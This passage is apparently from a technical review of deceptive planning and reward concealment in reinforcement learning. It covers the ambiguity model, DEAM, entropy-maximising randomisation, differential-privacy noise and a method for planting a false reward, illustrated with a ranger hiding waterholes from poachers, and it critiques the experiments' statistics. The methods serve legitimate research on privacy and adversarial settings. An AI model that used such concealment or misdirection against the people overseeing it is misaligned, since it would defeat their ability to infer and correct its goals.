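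The text has a minimum over the reward functions where the formula has a maximum. The two agree if the quantity being minimised is irrationality, since the best-fitting candidate has the highest Q-difference.

A more serious problem is that the two parts of the score have different scales. Q′ never exceeds 1, but the irrationality measure has no upper limit. Suppose every move gives the ranger a reward of −1, without discounting, and the ranger has just moved north to the centre square. Going north again is optimal for both waterholes and scores (1 − α) × 1 + α × 1 = 1. Going back south wastes two moves for both waterholes and scores (1 − α) × 0 + α × 3 = 3α. If α is above one third, the ranger turns back and will never reach the water. Liu and colleagues ran an agent with α = 0.5 that did arrive, so their program must have differed from the printed rule. They attribute its long paths to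 randomness, although the rule contains no random element. The "1 −" in the formula would make more sense if Δ were a ratio between 0 and 1, as in Masters and Sardina. Their values of α are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave in another implementation.

The rule also includes no test of whether a wasteful move conceals anything. If a naive observer compares costs, waste that is the same for every candidate cancels out. Suppose moves cost 1, there is no discounting, and the ranger steps west, which raises the probability of the north-west waterhole to 88 per cent. If the ranger then walks into the fence ten times, the probability stays at 88 per cent.

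Irrational behaviour can be more effective against a less naive observer. Masters and Sardina designed a recognition rule that gives less confident predictions when the agent's behaviour fits all the goals poorly. They tested it on a path that heads straight for one goal and then keeps looping back to the same square. Their rule gave that goal a probability of 0.98 on the first visit to the square, 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, when the three candidate goals were almost equally likely. Under the standard rule, the probability stayed at about 0.98. But an observer using the new rule can also treat falling confidence as a sign that the agent may be deceptive.

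### The 2021 experiment

Liu and colleagues compared an honest agent, the ambiguity model with δ = 0, and the irrationality model at two settings of α. They tested these on 40 path-planning problems, with eight arrangements of goals and rewards on each of five maps. Three maps were 49 by 49 squares, one with no obstacles, one with a few large obstacles and one with many small ones. The other two were 100 by 100, one with large islands and one with rooms and corridors. Each problem had three or five candidate destinations. The researchers also used ten maps from a version of the game Pacman, in which the agents learned approximate Q-functions from experience.

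A naive recognition program then analysed each path. The main measure was the average simulation value, which is positive when the program rates a decoy as more likely than the real reward function.

| Agent | Mean simulation value | Standard deviation | Comparison with honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | 0.17 | |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | 0.18 | p = .04 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.24 | p = .009 |
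| Irrationality, stronger setting | −0.009 | 0.21 | p < .001 |

The stronger irrationality setting is α = 0.5 in the description of the experiment but 0.6 in the statistical results. With this setting, the agent's paths were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest agent's. The ambiguity model took shorter paths than either irrationality agent, but its paths lengthened slightly with five candidates because the extra decoys drew the agent further off course. Liu and colleagues suggest using only some of the decoys when the true reward is very important.

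All four averages are negative, so the observer usually still rated the true goal above every decoy. But even a perfectly ambiguous agent would have a simulation value of only zero, because the observer would rate all the candidates equally. The ambiguity model closed about a third of the gap between the honest agent's score and zero. Entropy would have been a more natural score for these agents, but the experiment's results don't include it.

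The statistical evidence for the ambiguity model is weak on its own. The p = .04 result is one of three comparisons with the honest agent, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The test also appears to have treated the two agents' results as independent samples, even though both agents travelled the same maps. This probably made the test less sensitive, because differences between maps added noise.

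Lewis and Miller later ran both agents on the same 40 path-planning problems and compared them map by map. The average probability of the true goal was 0.74 for the honest agent and 0.65 for the ambiguity model (p < .001). The ambiguity model had a 15 per cent higher path cost and made 21.8 moves after its last deceptive point, compared with 29.0 for the honest agent. This is much better evidence that the effect is real, but the effect is modest, since the ambiguity model still makes almost 22 moves with its goal apparent.

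The irrationality model's higher scores are harder to interpret, because an agent can raise its average by wasting time. Suppose an honest agent averages −0.24 over a journey of 50 moves. If it first waits at its starting point for 150 moves, while the observer rates all the candidates equally, its average rises to −0.06, yet it still reveals its goal at the same point on the map. This effect could account for much of the stronger agent's lead, since its paths are up to four times the normal length. It can't explain much of the ambiguity model's result, because lengthening an honest path by 15 per cent in this way would improve the average by only about 0.03, and waiting at the start wouldn't reduce the number of moves after the last deceptive point.

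The recognition program may also have made the wandering agents seem more deceptive. Liu and colleagues cite two methods for it, one based on cost differences and one on cost ratios. Masters and Sardina prove that if an agent's path is wasteful enough, the ratio method rates the goal farthest from the start as most likely, wherever the agent is. With three or five candidate goals on a map, the farthest is usually a decoy. If the program used ratios, an aimless agent would therefore often have seemed deceptive.

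Long detours also reduce the agent's discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward collected on the 50th move counts for 61 per cent of its undiscounted value, and one collected on the 200th move for 14 per cent. Liu and colleagues accept that an honest agent may be the better choice where concealment matters only a little.

The ambiguity model kept its small advantage in a pursuit game that Lewis and Miller ran on grid maps. The pirate captured the honest agent in 64.5 per cent of trials and the ambiguity agent in 57.1 per cent. But their pirate judged each journey separately. The ambiguity model follows much the same path every time, and Cao and colleagues found that an observer who learned from repeated journeys soon began to predict where it was going.

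## Learning to conceal in an unknown environment

Value iteration gives the ambiguity model accurate Q-values for every state, including states the agent rarely visits. In an unknown environment, the agent has to use model-free learning instead, updating its Q-value estimates from the states and rewards that follow its actions. These estimates become accurate only for states the agent has visited often. Lewis and Miller traced the ambiguity model's poor model-free results to this problem and designed the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM) to solve it.

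### Practising on the wrong routes

The ambiguity model's learners train separately and without deception, so each soon spends most of its time on the direct route to its own goal. The concealing agent travels between those routes, where the learners have little experience. If the ranger's reserve were 49 squares wide, one learner would practise walking to the north-west waterhole and another to the north-east one, while the concealing ranger would go up the middle. Lewis and Miller mapped the squares the learners visited during training and found little overlap with the path the agent finally took.

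Poor Q-values cause errors in both parts of the model's rule. The progress filter lets through moves that lead away from the true goal, so on some maps the agent never arrives. The entropy calculation is also wrong, so revealing moves look ambiguous and vice versa. On one map, the agent turned away from its goal about halfway through the journey but did not head for a decoy. On another, it circled near the start until it returned to an area the learners knew.

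The Pacman agents that Liu and colleagues tested also learned from experience but still deceived the observer. This may be because they used linear function approximation, which applies what an agent learns in one position to other positions with similar features. Lewis and Miller's learners, by contrast, were neural networks that received only the agent's coordinates.

### How DEAM trains

DEAM trains all the learners together and lets the concealing policy decide where they go. Each learner has two parts, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates Q-values. At every step,

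1. each actor proposes an action,
2. the progress filter discards proposals that make too little progress towards the true reward,
3. DEAM uses the critics' Q-values to predict how uncertain a naive observer would be after each remaining proposal,
4. it chooses a proposal at random, favouring those that leave the observer more uncertain, and
5. it adds the result to every learner's memory, along with the reward that the learner's own candidate gives for that move.

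DEAM changes where the critics' training experience comes from, so their estimates improve along the deceptive path. Like the ambiguity model, it still plans only one move ahead.

The last step is possible because the designer knows all the candidate reward functions and can score any move under each of them. Every move the ranger makes can therefore train both learners. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Lewis and Miller use soft actor-critic, a standard one. They note that the ambiguity model could share experience too, but argue that this wouldn't solve its main problem, because the learners would still train on honest routes. Their experiments don't test the two changes separately, so they can't show how much each contributes to DEAM's advantage.

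The actors also make continuous movement possible. An agent that can move in any direction at any speed has infinitely many actions, so it can't check them all to find the most ambiguous one. DEAM considers only the action proposed by each candidate reward's actor. For the same reason, it can't find the exact maximum in the Q-difference formula, so it substitutes the Q-value of an action sampled from the candidate's actor.

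The drawback is that the best action may not be among the proposals. Suppose the ranger has moved north to the centre square. North and west are equally good for the north-west waterhole, and north and east are equally good for the north-east one. If each actor picks one of its two best moves at random, there is a one in four chance that neither proposes north. The filter then rejects east, and the ranger has to step west, which reveals the destination.

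### Why the choice starts out random

Always taking the proposal with the highest entropy would lead to bad choices early in training, when the Q-values are inaccurate and some learners' values are much larger than others'. Suppose learner A rates its own proposal 5 points above B's, while learner B rates its own only 0.5 points above A's. The table shows what DEAM would predict about the observer.

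| Proposal | Q-difference for A's candidate | Q-difference for B's candidate | Observer's probabilities (A, B) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0 | −0.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.96 |
| B's | −5 | 0 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.06 |

A's proposal looks far more ambiguous only because A's values are on a larger scale. An agent that always chose the proposal with the highest ambiguity score would choose A's every time. The resulting moves would tend to earn reward under A's candidate, which would raise A's values further and worsen the imbalance.

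DEAM therefore chooses proposal i, with entropy eᵢ, with probability

P(i) = exp(eᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(eⱼ / τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls the randomness. With τ = 1, DEAM would still choose B's proposal 29 per cent of the time. Lewis and Miller start at τ = 1 and repeatedly multiply it by 0.9 during training. A proposal with 0.1 bits more entropy than its only rival wins 52 per cent of the time at first, 69 per cent after 20 reductions, and almost always after 40. When they started with a low temperature or reduced it very quickly, the agent became unstable and took long paths. Multiplying by 0.75 each time worked as well as any slower reduction, so the randomness matters mainly at the start.

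### The test against a passive observer

Lewis and Miller first tested the agents against an observer who only watches. They used the 40 grid-map problems from the 2021 experiment and 32 problems with continuous movement. They left the maze out of the continuous set because even an honest agent took too long to train there. They compared DEAM with three other agents: an honest agent, the ambiguity model using value iteration, and a model-free ambiguity agent built from the same kind of actor-critic learners as DEAM. Masters and Sardina's naive recogniser estimated the probability of each goal. The table gives averages for the grid maps.

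| Agent | Probability of true goal | Path cost | Moves after last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity, value iteration | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
| Ambiguity, model-free | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 |

The model-free ambiguity agent's probability was low partly because some of its runs never reached the goal. After its last deceptive point, it made nearly three times as many moves as the honest agent.

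DEAM's average path cost in the table is about 1.3 times the honest agent's, and the model-free ambiguity agent's is about 2.0 times. Lewis and Miller's headline figures are lower, at 1.1 and 1.6, and may be medians, which a few very long paths would hardly affect. DEAM is clearly more efficient than the model-free agent by either measure.

They also conclude that DEAM performs about as well as the value-iteration agent, which had exact Q-values. The two did not differ significantly in the probability of the true goal or in path cost. But 40 problems are too few to rule out a modest difference, and DEAM's paths were 9 per cent longer on average and varied more. DEAM made fewer moves than the honest agent after the last deceptive point, but the evidence for this difference is borderline on the grid maps, with a p-value of about .05. The evidence is stronger with continuous movement, where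 DEAM averaged 30.3 such moves and the honest agent 39.1.

DEAM also learned faster than the ambiguity agent. Both model-free agents trained for 2.4 million steps on problems with three candidate goals and 3 million on problems with five. DEAM's path cost settled after about 70 per cent of those steps, while the ambiguity agent's never settled. On a 49 by 49 map, 70 per cent of 2.4 million steps is still about 700 steps per square. Few agents could practise that much outside a simulator, especially without being seen.

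### Controlling how much the agent conceals

In tests on all 72 problems, loosening the progress filter's threshold, δ, to trade reward for concealment lowered the probability of the true goal and lengthened the path, but often only because the agent never reached that goal. Lewis and Miller also tried starting with a loose threshold and tightening it during training to encourage exploration, but the agent still did not reach the goal consistently unless they tightened the threshold quickly.

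A deadline gives the designer better control. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) train an agent that knows how many steps it has left. It earns a deception bonus the first time it enters each square, but loses all its bonuses if it misses the deadline. They vary the deadline during training, so the agent learns to deceive only when it has time to spare. The trained agent takes a shortest route when it has no spare steps, and makes progressively larger detours towards the decoy when it has 30, 60 or 90. The designer can change the deadline at any time without retraining the agent.

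Fatemi and colleagues also address DEAM's need to retrain for every new problem. They trained their agents on six small grids, and the same policies worked on larger grids and in a simulated forest with continuous movement. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, but on the grids it also receives the shortest-path distance to each goal, and calculating that distance requires a map. The evidence for deception on new grids consists mainly of example paths, with start and goal positions that the researchers chose to show the method at its best. They considered only one decoy at a time.

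### The pursuit test

Lewis and Miller's second experiment was the pursuit game with the pirate. The scenario comes from *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022), in which a vehicle delivers valuable cargo to one of five possible destinations and a pirate tries to get there first. In Lewis and Miller's version, the pirate heads for the destination that the naive recogniser currently rates most likely, and moves at the same speed as the agent.

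The experiment consisted of ten trials with random starting positions on each of the 72 problems, 720 in all. On the grid maps, the pirate captured DEAM in 54.0 per cent of trials, the value-iteration ambiguity agent in 57.1 per cent, the honest agent in 64.5 per cent and the model-free ambiguity agent in 79.5 per cent. The model-free agents ranked in the same order with continuous movement.

With ten trials on each of 40 grid problems, chance could easily explain the gap of 3.1 percentage points between DEAM and the value-iteration agent. DEAM's lead of 10.5 points over the honest agent is more convincing, but the pirate still caught DEAM in more than half of the trials. In Cao and colleagues' later version of the test, where the observer learns from earlier journeys, capture rates rose over time for every agent.

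The model-free ambiguity agent did worst, although it had the lowest average probability of the true goal in the first experiment. It wasted so many moves that the pirate could start in the wrong direction and still overtake it.

### When deception helps the pursuer

Lewis and Miller expected the deceptive agents to have a larger advantage. They looked at individual trials and found some in which the pirate caught DEAM but not the honest agent, because DEAM's deceptive moves had slowed it down without delaying the pirate enough.

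Suppose the agent is 20 moves from its goal and the pirate is 22 moves from the same goal. If both go straight there, the agent wins by two moves. If the agent takes a detour that adds four moves, it arrives after 24 and loses unless the detour delays the pirate by at least three. In general, a detour improves the agent's position in the race only if it delays the pirate more than it delays the agent.

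If the detour lowers the probability of the true goal only from 90 to 60 per cent, the pirate keeps going and arrives two moves ahead of the agent. Lewis and Miller found that this often happens near the end of a journey, when the pirate is already confident.

A detour that makes the pirate believe in a decoy also fails if the decoy lies on the pirate's way to the true goal, because the pirate loses no time. Any score based on belief would still count the deception as a success. To avoid such detours, the agent has to know where the pirate is and predict its route. Neither DEAM nor the ambiguity model uses that information.

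Misleading an observer and avoiding harm are different objectives, and an agent trained for one may do badly at the other. If the danger is capture, the designer should reward the agent for staying ahead of the pursuer, and for keeping the observer uncertain only when that helps it stay ahead.

*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) scores deception only by its practical result. A Mover walks across a grid to one of two goals, both stocked with bananas. After each move, an Eater eats one banana from either goal or half a banana from each. The Mover wants to lose as few bananas as possible at its true goal. The Eater doesn't know which goal that is, and it tries to maximise the number of bananas it is guaranteed to eat there.

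They prove that the Mover should take a shortest path and make all its ambiguous moves first. When a move favours one goal over the other, the Eater's best strategy is to eat from the favoured goal. After an ambiguous move, the Eater should even up its prospects at the two goals.

On the ranger's grid, with the waterholes as the two goals, a Mover going north, north, west loses two bananas. One going west, north, north loses 2.5 because it reveals its goal too early. Going east, north, north, west, west, past the decoy, also loses 2.5 and takes two extra moves. An Eater who knew the true goal from the start would eat three bananas on either of the two shorter routes, so the ambiguous first route saves one banana, while pretending to head for the decoy saves no more than revealing the goal early. This result depends on the Eater's caution, since an Eater who committed everything to its best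 guess would be easier to lure to the wrong goal.

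## Why random actions and added noise still leak the reward over many journeys

A ranger who chooses moves at random can stop poachers from predicting the next one. But over many patrols, how often the ranger makes each move is still evidence about the reward. Liu and colleagues left this problem open but suggested a form of Q-learning with added noise as one answer. Designers have tried both random actions and noise in the calculations that produce the policy.

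### Inferring a reward from random behaviour

Maximum causal entropy IRL copes well with random behaviour because it expects it. Like the observer that Savas and colleagues used, it assumes an agent that values both reward and randomness. For a reward r, the agent follows the policy

RL(r) = arg max over π of { E_π[r] + H(π) }

E_π[r] is the expected discounted reward of policy π. The causal entropy H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over the journey, using natural logarithms. It rises when the agent spreads its choices over more actions.

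The observer uses the recordings to estimate the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often the agent takes each action in each state, and looks for a reward r̃ whose policy RL(r̃) reproduces it. For each candidate reward, the observer computes the largest total of reward and entropy any policy could achieve and subtracts the reward the recorded agent would have collected. It chooses the reward with the smallest gap, and the policy for that reward matches the agent's occupancy measure.

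### Scoring a recovered reward

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so an experimenter can't simply check whether the observer found the right numbers. Chirra and colleagues use two exact standards and three numerical scores:

- The recovered reward has the same ordering of policies as the true one if the two agree on which of any two policies earns more.
- It has the same optimal policies if the two agree on which policies are best. Agreement on the ordering guarantees this.
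- The Pearson correlation compares the two rewards entry by entry. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.
- The EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes potential shaping from both rewards, and then converts their correlation into a distance, √((1 − correlation) / 2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.
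- The true return is what a policy trained on the recovered reward earns under the true one.

These can disagree. Suppose a ranger visits one of three waterholes each day, and the true rewards for visiting them are 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows scores for three reward functions the poachers might recover.

| Recovered reward | Same ordering | Same optimal policy | Pearson correlation | EPIC distance | True return |
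|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | No | No | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The reward in the bottom row correlates much better with the true reward than the one in the middle row does, but it leads the poachers to the wrong waterhole. The bottom row would be better for poachers who want a rough idea of how the animals are spread, though those who can visit only one place would do better with the middle row.

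The ordering standard is stricter than it looks because it also covers random policies. A recovered reward of 1, 0.9 and 0 ranks the three waterholes correctly. But under the true reward, a ranger who tosses a coin between the first and the third earns 0.5 on average, the same as one who always visits the second. Under the recovered reward, the coin-tosser averages 0.5 and the other ranger earns 0.9. The poachers need the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards to order these policies correctly.

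Correlation can also be zero when the reward has leaked completely. Suppose the ranger gets 0 for reaching a crossroads, then 1 for turning left or 0 for turning right. The poachers infer a reward of 1 for reaching the crossroads, 0 for turning left and −1 for turning right. The Pearson correlation between the two rewards is zero, but every trip has the same total under both, so the poachers have learned everything that matters. The rewards differ only by potential shaping, which the EPIC distance is designed to ignore.

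### The most random policy that earns enough

Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues proposed maximum entropy intentional randomisation, or MEIR, in 2006. The agent follows the most random policy that still earns a set amount:

maximise H(π) subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min

The reward threshold E_min lies between the reward from choosing actions uniformly at random and the reward from the optimal policy. The method is appealing because the designer decides in advance how much reward to give up, and the agent then acts as unpredictably as that limit allows.

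Chirra and colleagues, Paruchuri among them, later proved that this policy gives the reward away. The proof has four steps.

1. Put a price λ on the threshold, and maximise H(π) + λ(E_π[r] − E_min) instead. Because the entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure and the constraints are linear, the right λ gives exactly the same policy.
2. The term λE_min is the same for every policy, so it drops out. The agent is maximising λE_π[r] + H(π), which makes its policy RL(λr).
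3. An observer using maximum causal entropy IRL finds a reward r̃ for which RL(r̃) is the observed policy. So RL(r̃) = RL(λr).
4. An earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that two rewards with the same entropy-seeking policy order all policies in the same way. Multiplying a reward by a positive λ doesn't change the ordering, so r̃ orders policies as the true reward does.

The MEIR agent behaves exactly as the observer's model predicts, and changing the reward threshold only changes λ. At the lowest threshold, λ is zero, so the agent acts uniformly at random and the observer learns nothing. At any threshold between the lowest and the maximum, the agent's behaviour reveals how the actions rank. At the maximum, the agent can take only optimal actions, which no finite λ produces, so its behaviour reveals which actions are best but not how the others compare.

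With the three waterholes and λ = 0.5, the ranger visits them with probabilities proportional to e^0.5, e^0.25 and e^0, or about 1.65, 1.28 and 1. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The poachers divide the first and second unrounded probabilities by the third and take logarithms, which gives 0.5 and 0.25. They therefore recover rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0, plus a constant they can't determine. They can't determine the scale either, because they don't know λ. But they know that the first waterhole is the best and that the second's reward is exactly halfway between the other two.

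*IR³* (2026) uses the same relationship to reconstruct the reward behind a language model fine-tuned with human feedback. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original model instead of with uniform randomness, so a response that fine-tuning made more likely must have a higher reward. The method trains a separate network to pick out the fine-tuned model's response from a set in which all the others come from the original model. The scores the network learns to give responses serve as the reconstructed reward.

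### How many recordings the observer needs

The proof assumes that the observer knows the occupancy measure exactly. When the observer has only a limited number of recordings, randomness does delay them in inferring the reward. The last column of the table gives the number of recorded visits after which there is a 95 per cent chance that the ranger has gone to the best waterhole more often than to the second-best.

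| λ | Visit probabilities | Average reward | Recorded visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.51 | about 26,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.58 | about 240 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79 | about 14 |

Dividing λ by ten multiplies the number of recordings by about a hundred. But a ranger who ignores the animals earns 0.5, so the ranger in the top row gives up nearly all the benefit of patrolling. A ranger who earns a useful amount reveals the best waterhole within a couple of weeks.

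Chirra and colleagues offer a general bound for limited recordings. They treat the agent as drawing a whole policy at random before each journey, with better policies likelier, and they bound the probability that the observer's estimate of this distribution is wrong by more than d after n journeys. The bound is of the order of

e^(|Π| − nd²)

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set the agent draws from. They define this set as all stochastic policies, of which there are infinitely many, so the bound is infinite. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is empty. Counting only deterministic policies doesn't rescue it. On the ranger's grid of nine squares with four moves each, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 of them. With d = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below 1 only after about 26 million journeys. After ten journeys, it would be informative only if the agent had fewer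 than ten policies to choose from.

The case for a fast leak therefore rests on experiments. Chirra and colleagues gave an observer ten demonstrations from MEIR agents in three settings:

- Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes that trap the agent;
- randomly generated MDPs with 28 to 40 states;
- a cyber security problem, in which an administrator keeps switching a network between configurations, some of which are harder to attack than others.

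The observer used IQ-Learn, a method related to maximum causal entropy IRL that works well with few demonstrations. A policy trained on the recovered reward earned almost as much as the optimal policy, even when the MEIR agent's threshold was very low. The reward leaked much faster than in the waterhole example. Two likely reasons are that each demonstration contains many moves and that a policy can earn well even if the reward it was trained on is wrong in some details.

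In a second test, the observer had the exact occupancy measure and used maximum causal entropy IRL. This should be the worst case for the agent, and the theorem implies that the EPIC distance should be close to zero everywhere. The results for MEIR were more mixed.

| Environment | Pearson correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
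| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 | 0.70 |

In Four Rooms, the agent patrols a grid whose rooms differ in average value. The leak is nearly total in the random MDPs and the smaller Frozen Lake, and weaker on the larger grids. Chirra and colleagues don't explain this pattern. Approximation may account for some of it, since the theorem applies to exact solutions, but the agents' training and the observer's inference were both approximate.

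The oddest result came from the cyber security environment, where MEIR hid the reward almost completely as measured by correlation. On that measure it did better than the method Chirra and colleagues propose as its replacement, although their text says their method did better in every environment. Yet in the test with ten demonstrations, a policy trained on the recovered reward came close to the optimum here too. The two tests used different IRL algorithms, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, an evaluation that reported only the correlation would have rated MEIR's policy as safe, even though an observer could learn from it how to act almost optimally.

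### What noise in the calculations guarantees

The other approach borrows differential privacy from research on databases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Someone who sees the output can therefore learn little about which of the two inputs produced it. Apart from the small allowance δ, an output can be at most 11 per cent more likely under one input than under the other when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. The guarantee also covers anything later calculated from the output.

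How this applies to rewards depends on which reward functions count as neighbours. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) treats two reward functions as neighbours if they differ by at most 1 everywhere. Its algorithm adds a random function to the Q-values throughout training, so that an observer who reads the finished Q-function can hardly tell neighbouring rewards apart. This noise works even with infinitely many states, where earlier methods would have needed unlimited noise. Wang and Hegde present the algorithm as protection against IRL.

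Differential privacy guarantees only that small differences between reward functions are hard to detect. Suppose a waterhole worth 10 is in either the north-west or the north-east corner. The two reward functions differ by 10 at each corner, so they aren't neighbours. Ten neighbouring steps lead from one to the other, and each step can multiply the probability of an output by e^ε. With ε = 1, a policy could be about 22,000 times as likely under one reward function as under the other without breaking the guarantee, even if δ is zero. A ranger who walks straight to the water is well within that limit. The noise would hide whether the waterhole is worth 10 or 11, but the poachers only need to know where it is.

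Chirra and colleagues also object that the size of the difference between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they have the same best policy. If the corners are worth 0.6 and 0.4, swapping the values changes each by only 0.2 but reverses the best policy. Doubling a reward of 10 changes it by 10 but does not change the best policy.

A designer could choose smaller units, so that the two waterholes count as neighbours, but the ranger would then have to behave almost identically wherever the water is. Let p be the probability that the ranger goes to the corner with the water, and suppose it is the same in both cases. With δ = 0, the guarantee requires p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), which caps p at 73 per cent for ε = 1 and at 52 per cent for ε = 0.1. No algorithm can exceed these limits, because going to the corner with the water is what the poachers are looking for.

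### One dose of noise for many journeys

If the agent draws fresh noise before every journey, an observer can average it out over many journeys. Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* by adding noise once, to the reward table, before any planning. The agent's behaviour and any inference from it are then calculated from the noisy rewards, so the differential privacy guarantee holds however many journeys the observer records and whatever IRL method the observer uses.

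But they define neighbours more narrowly than Wang and Hegde do, as two reward tables that differ in a single entry by at most b. For b = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 2.5. If one corner is worth 10 and the other nothing, noise of that size would reverse their order only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the poachers would recover a noisy reward that almost always ranks the right waterhole highest.

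Benvenuti and colleagues give designers guidelines for choosing rewards so that the goal states keep the highest values and the hazards keep the lowest after noise is added. In their simulations, a privacy level of ε = 1.3 reduced the reward by as little as 5 per cent on average. Such a small loss is good for an owner who wants to hide the exact reward values, but it suggests that the goal's location may still be exposed, because an agent that earns 95 per cent of the maximum is probably going to most of the same places.

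### Attacking the noisy policies

Prakash and colleagues used what they call a reward reconstruction attack to test whether noise protects rewards in practice. The attacker knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, and applies an IRL algorithm to the policy. On their 24 Frozen Lake maps, they trained eight private variants of three standard learning algorithms, including a deep Q-network with Wang and Hegde's noise. They used eight privacy levels, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 10, and compared the results with training without noise.

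The distance between the true reward and the reconstructed one had no clear relationship to ε on any of the four measures, although it should have grown as ε shrank if the noise worked. The distances were also close to those without noise. The choice of learning algorithm seemed to matter more. Policies from deep Q-networks protected the reward best and policies from value iteration worst, although they earned similar amounts of reward.

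Prakash and colleagues interpret the flat line as a failure of the noise. The line may be flat because the attack succeeds against every policy, or because it does badly even against policies without noise, so adding noise can't make it much worse. Their example maps show some of both. The attack recovered a bar of obstacles on one map and blocks of rewarding squares on another, but it got the middle wrong on a map where the agent kept to the edges.

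In the longer version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues also report that the reconstructed rewards had a variance of around 10⁻¹⁹ across repeated runs, which makes the runs practically identical. At ε = 0.5, value iteration was supposed to add noise with a standard deviation of 83 to every update, which should have made the values differ between runs. They had fixed the random seed at 0, so the repeats may all have used the same noise. If so, the repeats don't show how much the noise matters, and the flat line is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests.

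Chirra and colleagues later attacked Wang and Hegde's method with maximum causal entropy IRL and got a different result. The correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.31 in random MDPs, 0.11 in the smaller Frozen Lake and 0.09 in the smaller Four Rooms. For MEIR, the correlations were 0.98, 0.90 and 0.77. The agents in the two comparisons may not have been earning the same amounts, so the figures allow only a rough comparison, but Wang and Hegde's noise clearly did disrupt the inference.

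The amount of reward an agent loses when noise is added to its actions is hard to predict. When Chirra and colleagues increased the noise in Four Rooms, the expected reward varied widely across five training runs. MEIR lets a designer specify the minimum reward the agent will earn, whereas a designer using noisy Q-learning has to pick a noise level, train the agent to see what it earns, and perhaps start again.

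### Private rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer work on differential privacy mostly does not address an observer who watches the agent act. He (2026), in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, considers a service that learns from a series of users, each with a private reward function. The algorithm's guarantee, joint differential privacy, covers what other people can see, which is the policy the service releases and its actions towards everyone else. It does not cover the service's actions towards the user in question. According to the paper, hiding those as well can make the total loss grow in proportion to the number of users, so that the service never improves. The same conflict between privacy and performance limited the ranger to 73 per cent.

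With that exception, privacy adds only minor terms to the loss as the number of users grows. The guarantee would therefore protect a patient's preferences from other patients of an automated medical service, but not from someone who can see how the service treats that patient, because it leaves out the actions that an IRL observer would record.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tries to protect the visible behaviour, though the private quantity is a budget rather than a full reward function. A negotiating agent starts with a low offer and raises it towards the most it can pay, so the pattern of offers reveals the budget. Rani's agent adds random noise to each offer, with the most in the early rounds and almost none by the end, and caps offers at the budget.

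Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Without noise, three kinds of machine-learning attacker estimated the budget to within 5 per cent of that range in about 82 to 83 per cent of cases. With noise, they did so in 33 to 40 per cent of cases, while always guessing the middle of the range would succeed in about 10 per cent. The noise also lowered the agent's agreement rate from 97 to 90 per cent.

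These attackers had learned only from negotiations without noise, so part of the drop comes from their wrong model of the agent. Rani treats an attacker that adapts to the noise as a separate test. Adding more noise to the early offers also can't fully hide the budget. The last offers are nearly noiseless and no offer can exceed the budget, so in a long negotiation the highest offer comes close to revealing it. Rani acknowledges that capping offers at the budget can leak it, and suggests capping them at a public figure above the true budget instead.

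Most random noise does nothing to mislead the observer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a sensor that changes its behaviour deliberately instead. The adversary tests which utility functions could explain the sensor's responses, and the true utility normally passes this test by some margin. The sensor shrinks that margin by a chosen fraction, η, while changing its responses as little as it can. At η = 1 the true utility only just passes, so an adversary who picks a utility from the middle of those that pass will get it wrong.

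However, the true utility still passes the test, so the adversary can't rule it out. Chirra and colleagues go further in their remedy for MEIR. The agent earns an anti-reward for departing from its optimal behaviour, so that a false reward best explains what it does.

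## Rewarding misleading behaviour and planting a false reward

To fix MEIR's leak, Chirra and colleagues replaced the entropy in its objective with an anti-reward for departing from optimal behaviour. They call the new method Max Misinformation:

maximise E_π[anti-reward] subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min

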